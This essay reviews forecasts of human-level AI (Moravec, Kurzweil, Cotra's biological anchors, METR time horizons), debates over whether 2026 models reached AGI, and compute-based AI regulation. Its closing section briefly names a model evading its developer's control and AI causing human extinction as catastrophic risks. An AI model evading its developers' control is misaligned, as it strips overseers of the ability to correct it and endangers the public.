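Moravec's critics and defenders disagree about what he expected the hardware to do. Yudkowsky's 2021 essay is an invented dialogue in which Moravec predicts human-level AI for about 2010. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defended Moravec in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). Karnofsky took the predicted date to be between 2010 and 2020 and called the prediction impressive for its time.

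Moravec's own words support neither version. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, Christiano traced the 2010 date to the sentence about a $10 million supercomputer, which is about hardware. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, pointed to a heading in the same book, "Human equivalence in 40 years", which means 2028. He also found a passage about robots that would work alongside people in half a century, with perception and movement similar to ours but far better reasoning.

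The later dates also fit Moravec's theory better. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, wrote that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power". He thought progress needed many researchers with powerful machines of their own, so a single supercomputer in 2010 would not have been enough. He therefore predicted human-level machines for roughly 2028 to 2038, and those dates have not passed yet. Critics are right, though, that Moravec set out in 2004 to say when human-level robotic intelligence would arrive but gave dates only for computers.

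### Kurzweil and the software objection

Bostrom (1998) used the same method in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, combining estimates of the brain's processing power with hardware trends to argue that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century.

Kurzweil made the best-known forecast. In 2001 he estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 operations per second, two hundred times Moravec's last figure, and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023. He allowed a few more years for software and predicted that a machine would pass Turing's test by 2029. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that it would. His price forecast was too optimistic. A $1,600 graphics card from late 2022 performs about 8 × 10^13 standard operations per second, less than 1/200 of his estimate for the brain, although it is considerably faster at the low-precision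 arithmetic that neural networks can use.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued in "One Half of a Manifesto" (2000) that software does not improve as hardware does. He thought programs instead became slower and more bloated as processors got faster, using up the added capacity. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in "The Singularity Isn't Near" (2011) that human-level software would require a scientific understanding of how thinking works. They said this understanding does not double on a schedule, and that each advance reveals more complexity to explain.

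Kurzweil replied with a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988. By 2003 it took about a minute, 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

This answers Lanier, since some software clearly does improve enormously, but not Allen and Greaves, because researchers in 1988 already knew how to solve planning problems and only had to find faster ways. Allen and Greaves's argument is weaker now because they assumed that people would have to understand thinking before they could write a program for it, and training has since produced capable programs that nobody fully understands. Kurzweil did not foresee this either, as he expected the software to come largely from studying the brain in detail.

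### From running a brain to training one

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the computing power needed to run a human-level AI. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a draft report that instead estimated the computing power needed to train transformative AI. Karnofsky's summary of the report, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, describes this as AI powerful enough to bring about "a new, qualitatively different future".

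Cotra had no direct way to find out how much training such a system would need, so she used six biological anchors, which are estimates based on the brain, a human lifetime or evolution. She weighted each by how plausible she found it.

| Anchor | What the estimate is based on | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation one brain does while growing up | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network trained on tasks that last seconds or minutes | 20% |
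| Medium horizon | The same network, with tasks that last hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same network, with tasks that last months or years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many weights as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | The computation done by all nervous systems in the history of animal life | 10% |

The remaining 10 per cent was for the possibility that no amount of compute would be enough with the methods of 2020.

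Carlsmith thought that 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough to match the brain. Someone aged 32 has lived for about 10^9 seconds, so matching their brain's computation over that time would take about 10^24 FLOP. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about a third of this lifetime figure, while GPT-4 took 20 times the lifetime figure and Grok 4 about 500 times. Even at 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of the range Carlsmith considered most plausible, a lifetime comes to 10^26 FLOP, which Grok 4 also passed.

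GPT-4 did not do the full range of intellectual work as well as a capable adult, so a lifetime's worth of computation is not enough to reach human-level thinking in systems trained as GPT-4 was. One reason is that evolution has already shaped a baby's brain to learn the things people need to learn, whereas such a system starts as a network with random weights. The estimate of a lifetime's computation does not include evolution's contribution.

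For the three anchors based on a brain-sized network, training compute is roughly

F × H × n,

where F is the compute needed for one second of the network's activity and n is the number of training examples. The horizon, H, is how many seconds the network has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A network learning to predict the next word finds out immediately, but one learning to manage a project may have to wait months. Yudkowsky quotes the report's figures as 10^16 FLOP for F and 10^13 for n. A horizon of one second then requires 10^29 FLOP, a day about 10^34 and a year about 3 × 10^36.

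Evolution gives the highest estimate. Cotra put it at about 10^41 FLOP, though the blogger Scott Alexander gives 10^45 in the later of his two articles on the report. Nearly all of it comes from nematodes, tiny worms so numerous that other animals hardly affect the total. According to Karnofsky, even this anchor alone would imply about a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI this century.

Cotra then assumed that better methods would halve the required compute every two to three years, that computing would become cheaper, and that developers would spend more on it. Alexander reports in *Biological Anchors* (2022) that she estimated a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

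These are probabilities that some project could afford the necessary training, not that transformative AI would exist. She expected them to be too high for the next few years, because data and testing might cause delays even when the compute was affordable, and too low for dates as late as 2075, because somebody would probably have found an entirely different method by then.

### The 20-watt brain

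Yudkowsky thought that better estimates could not fix the method. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He argued that they also use computation very differently, and that people find the comparison of computing power more convincing only because they know less about how either one turns computation into thought.

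In his view, the date depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about making AI, and how much power AI needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the first on a graph but have hardly any information about the other two. Knowledge tends to grow, so the power required falls over time, and human-level AI becomes possible once the available power meets the requirement, a point that a biological estimate doesn't identify.

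Yudkowsky also tested Cotra's assumption about methods against the past. If the required compute halves every two to three years, methods became about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. The techniques of 2006 should then have been able to match any AI system of 2021 with about 50 times as much compute. Yudkowsky found this absurd, since the networks of 2006 stopped working if they had more than a few layers. The chess experiments support him, because Rebel would have needed at least 70 million times more computing power to catch up with Stockfish. A single rate of improvement can describe gradual gains in efficiency, but not a switch from a method that stops improving with more compute to one that keeps improving.

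One of his own predictions has held up less well. He suspected that a network with GPT-3's design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would level off "not very far beyond the GPT-3 level". OpenAI's later models kept getting better at predicting text, though much of their gain in ability came from reinforcement learning, which was not part of the method he described.

### Why compute might still be informative

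Shulman stressed that computing power had grown far more than the number of researchers. He wrote that a forecast should include compute, labour and time, but that compute deserves the most attention because it is the largest source of change. He pointed to studies that separate the effects of hardware and software, including the chess experiments, and to what happened when researchers began to use graphics chips for AI. This is a good reason to expect more compute to bring more progress, but it doesn't show how much progress human-level AI would require. Kosoy noted that even if the argument makes biological estimates useful as upper limits, it gives no reason to trust the figure for a brain-sized network.

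Karnofsky answered the energy example. He said he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI systems reliably improved as they used more power, if they had begun to show insect-like abilities at about the power an insect uses, and if no better measure were available. He thought computation met conditions like these and energy did not. This is a fair answer, because the case for counting operations rests on the observed relation between compute and performance. But forecasters can infer from this relation only that performance will rise. To estimate where human level lies on the curve, they still need the biological estimate, which the relation does not support.

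Karnofsky's main defence, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, was that the estimates set limits on the date and were never meant to pinpoint it. He agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. If a crude and expensive way to build transformative AI becomes affordable in a certain year, then somebody will probably have built it by that year, either that way or a cheaper one. The argument depends on the crude way working. Yudkowsky thought it probably would not, while Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to it probably would.

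A reader who commented on Karnofsky's reply saw another gap. Language models can learn from the huge amount of existing text, but nobody knows what data or practice tasks would teach a system everything else it needs. If the right training material does not exist, human-level AI could still be far off when the compute becomes affordable. Kokotajlo answered that a company spending $10 billion on a training run could use a tenth of that sum to pay 2,000 professionals for five years to produce the material. That is a reasonable answer for skills that experts can teach and check within a few hours or days, but a weaker one for skills whose results take years to appear.

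### How the forecast has fared

In February 2026, Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He concluded that Cotra had been right to expect steady progress from larger training runs and had predicted the growth in spending fairly well, but that 2052 no longer looked plausible. Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022, and most current forecasts range from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

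He blames the error mainly on Cotra's estimate of how fast training methods improve. Cotra assumed that better methods would make training about 1.3 times more efficient each year, whereas Epoch AI later estimated 3 times. When growth in the compute itself is included, effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year on Cotra's figures and 10.7-fold on Epoch AI's.

A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Alexander says that the model required effective compute to grow about a trillionfold (twelve orders of magnitude) from its 2020 level. At constant growth rates, it would reach that level on the following dates.

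| Assumptions | Growth in compute per year | Gain from methods per year | Combined | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both of Cotra's figures | 2.8× | 1.3× | 3.6× | 2042 |
| Epoch AI's figure for compute only | 3.6× | 1.3× | 4.7× | 2038 |
| Epoch AI's figure for methods only | 2.8× | 3.0× | 8.4× | 2033 |
| Both of Epoch AI's figures | 3.6× | 3.0× | 10.7× | 2032 |

Cotra's own median was ten years later than the date in the first row because she expected growth in spending to slow. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, extended her model to include AI that speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's version in 2025, it gave 2030.

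Cotra had warned readers that she had done "very little research" on this number and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. Her principal source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, had halved about every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of two to three years, because researchers can work directly on a narrow test like that one but not on a transformative system that nobody has built. Alexander argues that the study was a poor guide because matching an old result is easy, with most of the improvements already made, and that methods improve much faster at the frontier.

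Some critics of the report suspect a different cause. A forecaster can adjust an input this uncertain, perhaps without noticing, until the answer sounds reasonable. Yudkowsky had cited Platt's law, a half-serious rule that people always predict human-level AI in about thirty years, and Cotra's median was 32 years away. A reader collected past forecasts and found a median of 25 years ahead, excluding dates after 2100, though Karnofsky doubted that the rule fits the data well.

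The calculation above gives a rough idea of how much her adjustment could have mattered. With a halving time of 16 months, methods improve 1.7-fold a year and the date moves from 2042 to 2038. With Epoch AI's figure for methods, it moves to 2033. So her caution accounts for less than half of the nine-year difference, and the rest comes from relying on a study of image recognition. Other choices in the model could still have biased the date.

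Other critics do not accept that one wrong number explains the failure. Averaging several estimates reduces error only if each is roughly sensible, and they see no reason to think that a figure dominated by nematodes meets that condition. Alexander replies that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the date. But the forecast then depends on that single anchor, and no evidence shows that it is right.

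Critics also point out that some recent progress came from models that reason for longer before answering, which a forecast based on training compute leaves out. Alexander thinks this change is real but too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude.

The corrected date is also uncertain, because estimates of how fast methods improve vary widely. Epoch AI's essay gives a range of 2-fold to 50-fold a year, and the simplified calculation then gives dates from 2025 to 2034. Many of the gains from better methods also depend on scale, so a forecast that multiplies growth in compute by improvement in methods may count some progress twice.

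It is also too early to say that Cotra's forecast failed. Her median date is more than 25 years away, and she put the chance of arrival by 2031 at 10 per cent. So far the evidence counts against some of her inputs. Alexander notes that the corrected model matches what people now expect, but both could be wrong.

### What forecasters use now

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised Cotra's model for treating uncertain rates as fixed numbers, which made its range of dates too narrow. Forecasters can fix that within her framework. The brain-based estimates are harder to fix, and forecasters have mostly replaced them.

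In the 2021 discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, Kokotajlo had already moved away from such anchors and gave little weight to the one based on a brain-sized network. He preferred to describe specific systems that somebody could train with 10^35 FLOP and the methods of 2020, and to ask what would stop them from being transformative. This still relies on judgement, but people can examine a described system for weaknesses, which they cannot do with a count of nerve cells.

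Today's forecasters can also measure AI directly. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Forecasters extend the trend in time horizons to the length they think matters. At the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo and his colleagues guess that AI could seriously speed up its own development once its horizon reaches between a few weeks and a few months. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the horizon's doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, going from 16 hours to two working weeks would take about 10 months, and reaching three working months would take about 21 months in total.

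Time horizons have two advantages over brain estimates. They measure what systems can do, so they include the effects of better methods, better data and longer reasoning without separate estimates of each. They can also show within months that a forecast is wrong, whereas nobody could check Moravec's figure for the brain by building a faster computer.

But the forecaster still has to guess a threshold and extend a line to it, as Moravec did. If AI needs a horizon ten times longer than expected, the date moves about 14 months later at the current rate, and more if progress slows. Success on well-defined test tasks may also be weak evidence of success at work where the goal is unclear and the results take years to appear. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so every forecast of this kind now extends the trend beyond what anyone can measure well.

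## Have computers reached human-level thinking, and what brought them this far?

Some people in the industry think forecasts of human-level AI are already out of date. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said of artificial general intelligence (AGI), "For me personally, I do think we're there." Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. This matters because a model can pass one reasonable test of human-level thinking and fail another.

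### Four ways to define human level

Turing's imitation game is the oldest test. In 1950 Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the game with four systems. Participants talked to a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. They chose GPT-4.5 over the person 73 per cent of the time, so they identified the machine in only 27 per cent of cases.

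The result depended heavily on the instructions. Jones and Bergen had told GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who used internet slang. Without that character, participants chose it as the human only 36 per cent of the time. They chose GPT-4o, also without a character, 21 per cent of the time, and ELIZA, a keyword program from 1966, 23 per cent. GPT-4o uses vastly more computing power than ELIZA and can do far more, but it presumably talked like an AI assistant, so a short conversation is partly a test of how a program talks.

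Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his colleagues proposed a broader test in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They count a system as AGI if it matches a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its thinking. The test covers ten abilities, each worth ten points. These abilities come from a theory that psychologists developed from human intelligence tests.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
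|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving what it knows | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored zero on storing long-term memories. Its weights don't change after training, so it keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless other software saves it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that a system with such gaps fails this test, because the definition requires parity in every ability. The paper also notes that Hendrycks and colleagues don't say whether performance that depends on careful prompting should count. Counting it could make a large difference, as GPT-4.5's results in the imitation game show.

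Hendrycks and colleagues gave every ability the same weight to emphasise breadth, but ten points may not be the right deduction for a zero in memory. In 1953 surgeons removed part of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy, and afterwards he could form hardly any new lasting memories. He still scored above average on intelligence tests, and nobody would say that he couldn't think. But he couldn't have learned a new profession, and human-level performance includes work that people can do only after months of learning.

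The Forecasting Research Institute set a much higher standard in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It asked forecasters when AI would do better than 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. No person meets that standard, since nobody is among the best tenth of lawyers, accountants and chemists at once. Assuming such a system arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050. The institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026, before GPT-6 Astra. The institute thinks the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

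In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a different kind of test, one that measures how efficiently a system learns something new. He argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill at any single task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. ARC Prize, the foundation he helped start, accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition matters most for the claim about computing power, because skills that a company obtained simply by training on more of everything don't count toward it.

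### What the best models can do

Results in mathematics make the best case that computers have reached human level. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent (rounded to 98 in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*). Epoch AI had corrected many of the problems in between, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't account for most of the rise.

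On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had developed it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two organisations that work on Lean confirmed it within a day. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics.

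Few mathematicians could have contributed what Claude did, but the same kind of system can be unreliable at much easier work. In the tables OpenAI published with Astra, the model came last on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult questions from many subjects, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra scored the same as its predecessor on an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. Astra gave false answers less often than its predecessor, but it did worse on customer support for a bank and on reasoning over long documents.

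This unreliability is clearest on long tasks. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that the model can complete with a given chance of success. At a 50 per cent chance, the horizon rose from about four minutes for GPT-4 to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026. Most employers would want better odds. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 14.5 hours at 50 per cent but only about an hour at 80 per cent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how these estimates come from a curve fitted to each model's results. If the same curve holds at higher success rates, the horizon for Opus 4.6 falls to about 14 minutes at 90 per cent.

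METR calls time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable. METR (2026) reports that its results have become more sensitive to choices in the analysis as models complete most of its tasks. When it corrected one modelling mistake, the 50 per cent horizons of recent models fell by up to a fifth, while those of older models changed less.

Newer models still have trouble repeating their successes. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's results on questions about real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spends on medical transport. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, answered 62.5 per cent of these questions correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally difficult, it would have been right on about 91 per cent of attempts, and an analyst with that record would need somebody to check all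 their work.

Some work also lacks a quick check for correctness. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 on the research questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with another model on one of the papers had much the same outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and both models have since had successors. Still, running experiments competently is easier to train and test than judging whether they support a conclusion worth publishing.

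### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's test of learning, separates some of the causes behind these results. Its small puzzle games come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. The score falls if a system fails levels or takes more actions than people do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. A harness is the ordinary software that manages a model's memory, tools and repeated attempts.

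The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness used two features OpenAI built for its models. One preserved the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. The other, called compaction, summarised conversations that grew too long so the model could continue without losing what it had learned.

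OpenAI had studied the effect of these features about five weeks before Astra's release. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what happened to an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in ARC Prize's official harness:

1. The model reasoned privately about the game and chose an action.
2. The harness kept the action and a brief note but discarded the reasoning.
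3. For the next move, the model had to interpret the game again from the record.
4. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part of it.

Without its earlier reasoning, Sol had only the previous moves and a few notes to go on at each turn, so even a very capable model could waste most of its effort working out what it had already worked out. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote only a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in attributing a poor score to something other than its model, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra show an effect in the same direction.

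ARC Prize also varied Astra's reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works things out before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Standard harness, raising the effort from low to maximum more than tripled the score, though for some reason the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. With the Provider Adapter, effort made almost no difference. This is probably because the extra reasoning in the Standard harness mostly went into recovering what the model had forgotten. More computation at each move therefore partly made up for a bad arrangement of memory, but it was expensive. The run that scored 62.7 per cent cost about $26,000, while the one that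 scored 99.9 per cent cost less than $19,000.

So a few lines of ordinary software raised the score more than all the extra reasoning did. But the harness contains no information about the games, and a weaker model gains less from it. TNW points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol had used the Standard harness. When both models used that harness, Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol, and changing Astra's harness added another 37. On the public games, the change of harness gave Sol only 25 points. The two sets of games differ, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model gains more from better memory if it can make good use of the stored information.

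The 55 points can't be divided further between computing power and method. OpenAI's announcement of the model attributes it to "years of research and big bets" across pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and OpenAI has not published how much training compute Astra used. The experiment isolates only the part that came from neither training nor extra reasoning.

Other harnesses have produced even larger gains. TNW reports that with one from Nvidia, Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2 per cent to completing every level. Another, called PRO-LONG, let Astra write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, added rules for fighting, modelled the patrols and checked its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize warns that these results come from a model with tools, and that the people it tested had none.

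People disagree about which of the two scores is fair. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports complaints that the Provider Adapter is proprietary and that rival developers can't use it. But TNW says its features are documented and any OpenAI customer can call them. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it allows like-for-like comparisons, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

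The 62.7 per cent figure is better for comparing models, but 99.9 per cent is more informative for comparing computers with people, because people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The harness helps determine what the hardware does, so it is as much a part of the program as the weights are.

ARC Prize also tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure for longer. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 per cent, because many people fail levels or wander about. Even Astra's lower score may therefore be above the average person's.

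Whether Astra learns "as efficiently as a human" depends on the measure. It needs fewer actions than people do, but it costs far more. People earned about $13 for each game they attempted, and the cost of Astra's best run would have covered nearly 1,500 such attempts. ARC Prize estimates that a brain uses less than a tenth of a cent of electricity during one game. None of these comparisons includes the cost of training the model or raising the person.

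Other companies caught up within weeks. ARC Prize's *Results* lists November 2026 scores of 99.09 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 97.72 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 100 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, probably all achieved with harnesses that preserve reasoning. Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82 per cent in October, although it reached 89 per cent on the first ARC-AGI test. Its size might not be the only reason for the low score, because it may have run in a more basic harness.

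### Has AI already reached human level?

Seven months before Astra, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that it does. They judged machines by the evidence that people use to judge one another. Erika Johnson describes their three levels in a summary for the University of California. The first requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second requires olympiad medals, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people make. They argued that leading language models had already reached the first two levels, and that the third is unnecessary because general intelligence doesn't require doing better than humans.

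This argument relies on behaviour, so it would be equally good whether the behaviour came from raw computing power, clever methods or both. The Riemann proof has strengthened it, because Claude contributed to a discovery of the third kind, although a mathematician chose the direction. But the three levels mostly measure what models do best. Whether a system can do the full range of intellectual work depends on what it does worst, and the evidence there is much less favourable.

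Critics have also objected that the comparison treats people and language models as two black boxes. They argue that the concept of intelligence comes from human minds, whose workings are still partly unknown, whereas engineers designed language models and know that they work by predicting tokens. This objection rests entirely on how the models work. But engineers can know how a network was trained without knowing what it learned, as the network that learned trigonometry on its own shows. And an objection about understanding, like Searle's, isn't evidence against how well the models perform.

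Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the method is wrong. When Elon Musk greeted the Riemann proof as the arrival of superintelligence, LeCun replied that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while AI companies have billions of hours of driving data but still have no car that can drive itself everywhere. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes a reader who answered that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training.

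Those years do include a great deal of practice at seeing and moving, but they still amount to far less than billions of hours. LeCun's examples are evidence that current methods need much more experience than people do. They are weaker evidence about intellectual work, because driving and handling objects are largely physical skills. Robots are also improving at narrow jobs. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's robots sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 per cent success rate.

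The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who disputed in September that Astra was AGI, has argued for decades that neural networks need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules. In 2025 he claimed that recent models had improved partly because they could run ordinary code, which he regards as a step towards that combination. The effect of the harness on ARC-AGI-3 partly supports him, since a harness is ordinary code. So does the notation Astra invented for its notes, in which it recorded the games' rules and its plans almost as a programmer would. But the notation came from training rather than being built into the model, and Marcus tends to play down the role of training.

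Andrej Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He said models lacked several things, including the ability to keep learning and to use a computer as an office worker does. In his experience leading work on self-driving cars at Tesla, moving from 90 per cent reliability to 99 per cent takes about as much work as reaching 90 per cent, and each further nine takes as much again.

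Some of the gaps on his list have since narrowed. OpenAI reports that Astra completed 72.6 per cent of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. But on Karpathy's account, a system that is right about 91 per cent of the time has reached only the first "nine" of reliability, and a more powerful machine will not automatically reach further nines, such as 99 or 99.9 per cent.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expects AGI much sooner, in 2028 or 2029. The Tom's Guide article *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he too named continuous learning, memory and consistency as unsolved problems. He and Karpathy disagree more about how long it will take to solve such problems than about what they are.

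ARC Prize, whose test Astra had just saturated, declined to call the model AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as quoted by TNW. When ARC Prize launched the test, ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI, because the games are small and closed, with fixed rules and definite goals. This caution is justified if human level means the full range of a capable adult's intellectual work. Astra learned each game faster than most people, but a game lasts minutes or hours, while an employee has to keep learning the same job for years.

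Engineers can extend the approach that worked in the games by giving a model longer notes, better summaries and a way to search them. But the model's weights would stay the same, so it would have to read about its experience each time instead of becoming more skilled through it. Nobody has shown whether good enough notes can substitute for learning that changes the weights. If they can, better harnesses and reliable engineering could close much of the remaining gap. Otherwise, researchers need a way for models to change their own weights safely as they work, and more computing power will help mainly by letting researchers try more ideas.

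## What does the answer change for catastrophic risk and for laws that count compute?

If AI reaches human-level thinking only as companies build bigger computers, outsiders can watch it get closer, but they may see little beforehand if it gets there because someone finds a way for models to keep learning on the job. What is holding AI back therefore affects how much warning governments get and whether restricting chips would slow AI down.

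California's 2025 law SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one where a leading AI model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The model might do this by helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. None of these requires human-level thinking at every task, because a model can be very good at hacking but bad at running a company. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task could cause human extinction.

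### When computing power is the limit

Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that this makes compute a good means of regulating AI, because regulators can detect it, measure it and withhold it, and very few companies make the most advanced chips. If the bottleneck claim is right, a government that limits chips also limits what AI can do, and it can anticipate the next advance by watching for new data centres.

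Even then, the developer of a dangerous model could run many copies of it at once. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^26 FLOP over 100 days, which takes about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. If the model has 100 billion weights, it uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOP for each token it produces, or 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s at 100 tokens a second. The training chips could therefore run almost 600,000 copies at that speed. Limits on memory and data transfer would reduce the number, but it would still be very large.

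### When a discovery meets existing hardware

If the software for powerful AI is discovered when the hardware to run many systems already exists (a hardware overhang), the first system would probably be followed by many more, as AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* explains. If the hardware is still expensive when the software is discovered, there would be few systems at first, and more as chips became cheaper.

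In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), Shulman and Sandberg examined the argument, which they attributed to Moravec and others, that cheap processing power would lead to human-level software within about two decades. In a blog post about their work, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg reported their conclusion that the rise to superhuman AI would probably be slower and more predictable if it came early. The longer the software takes, the more cheap hardware is available when it arrives.

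For example, suppose the world's AI chips perform 10^20 FLOP/s in total and nobody can add more for now. A system with some dangerous ability takes 10^27 FLOP to train and 10^17 FLOP/s to run. Then somebody publishes a method that cuts both requirements by a factor of 100.

| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Time to train one system on all the chips | 116 days | 28 hours |
| Systems the chips could train in 116 days | 1 | 100 |
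| Share of the chips needed to train one system in 116 days | 100% | 1% |
| Copies the chips could run at once | 1,000 | 100,000 |

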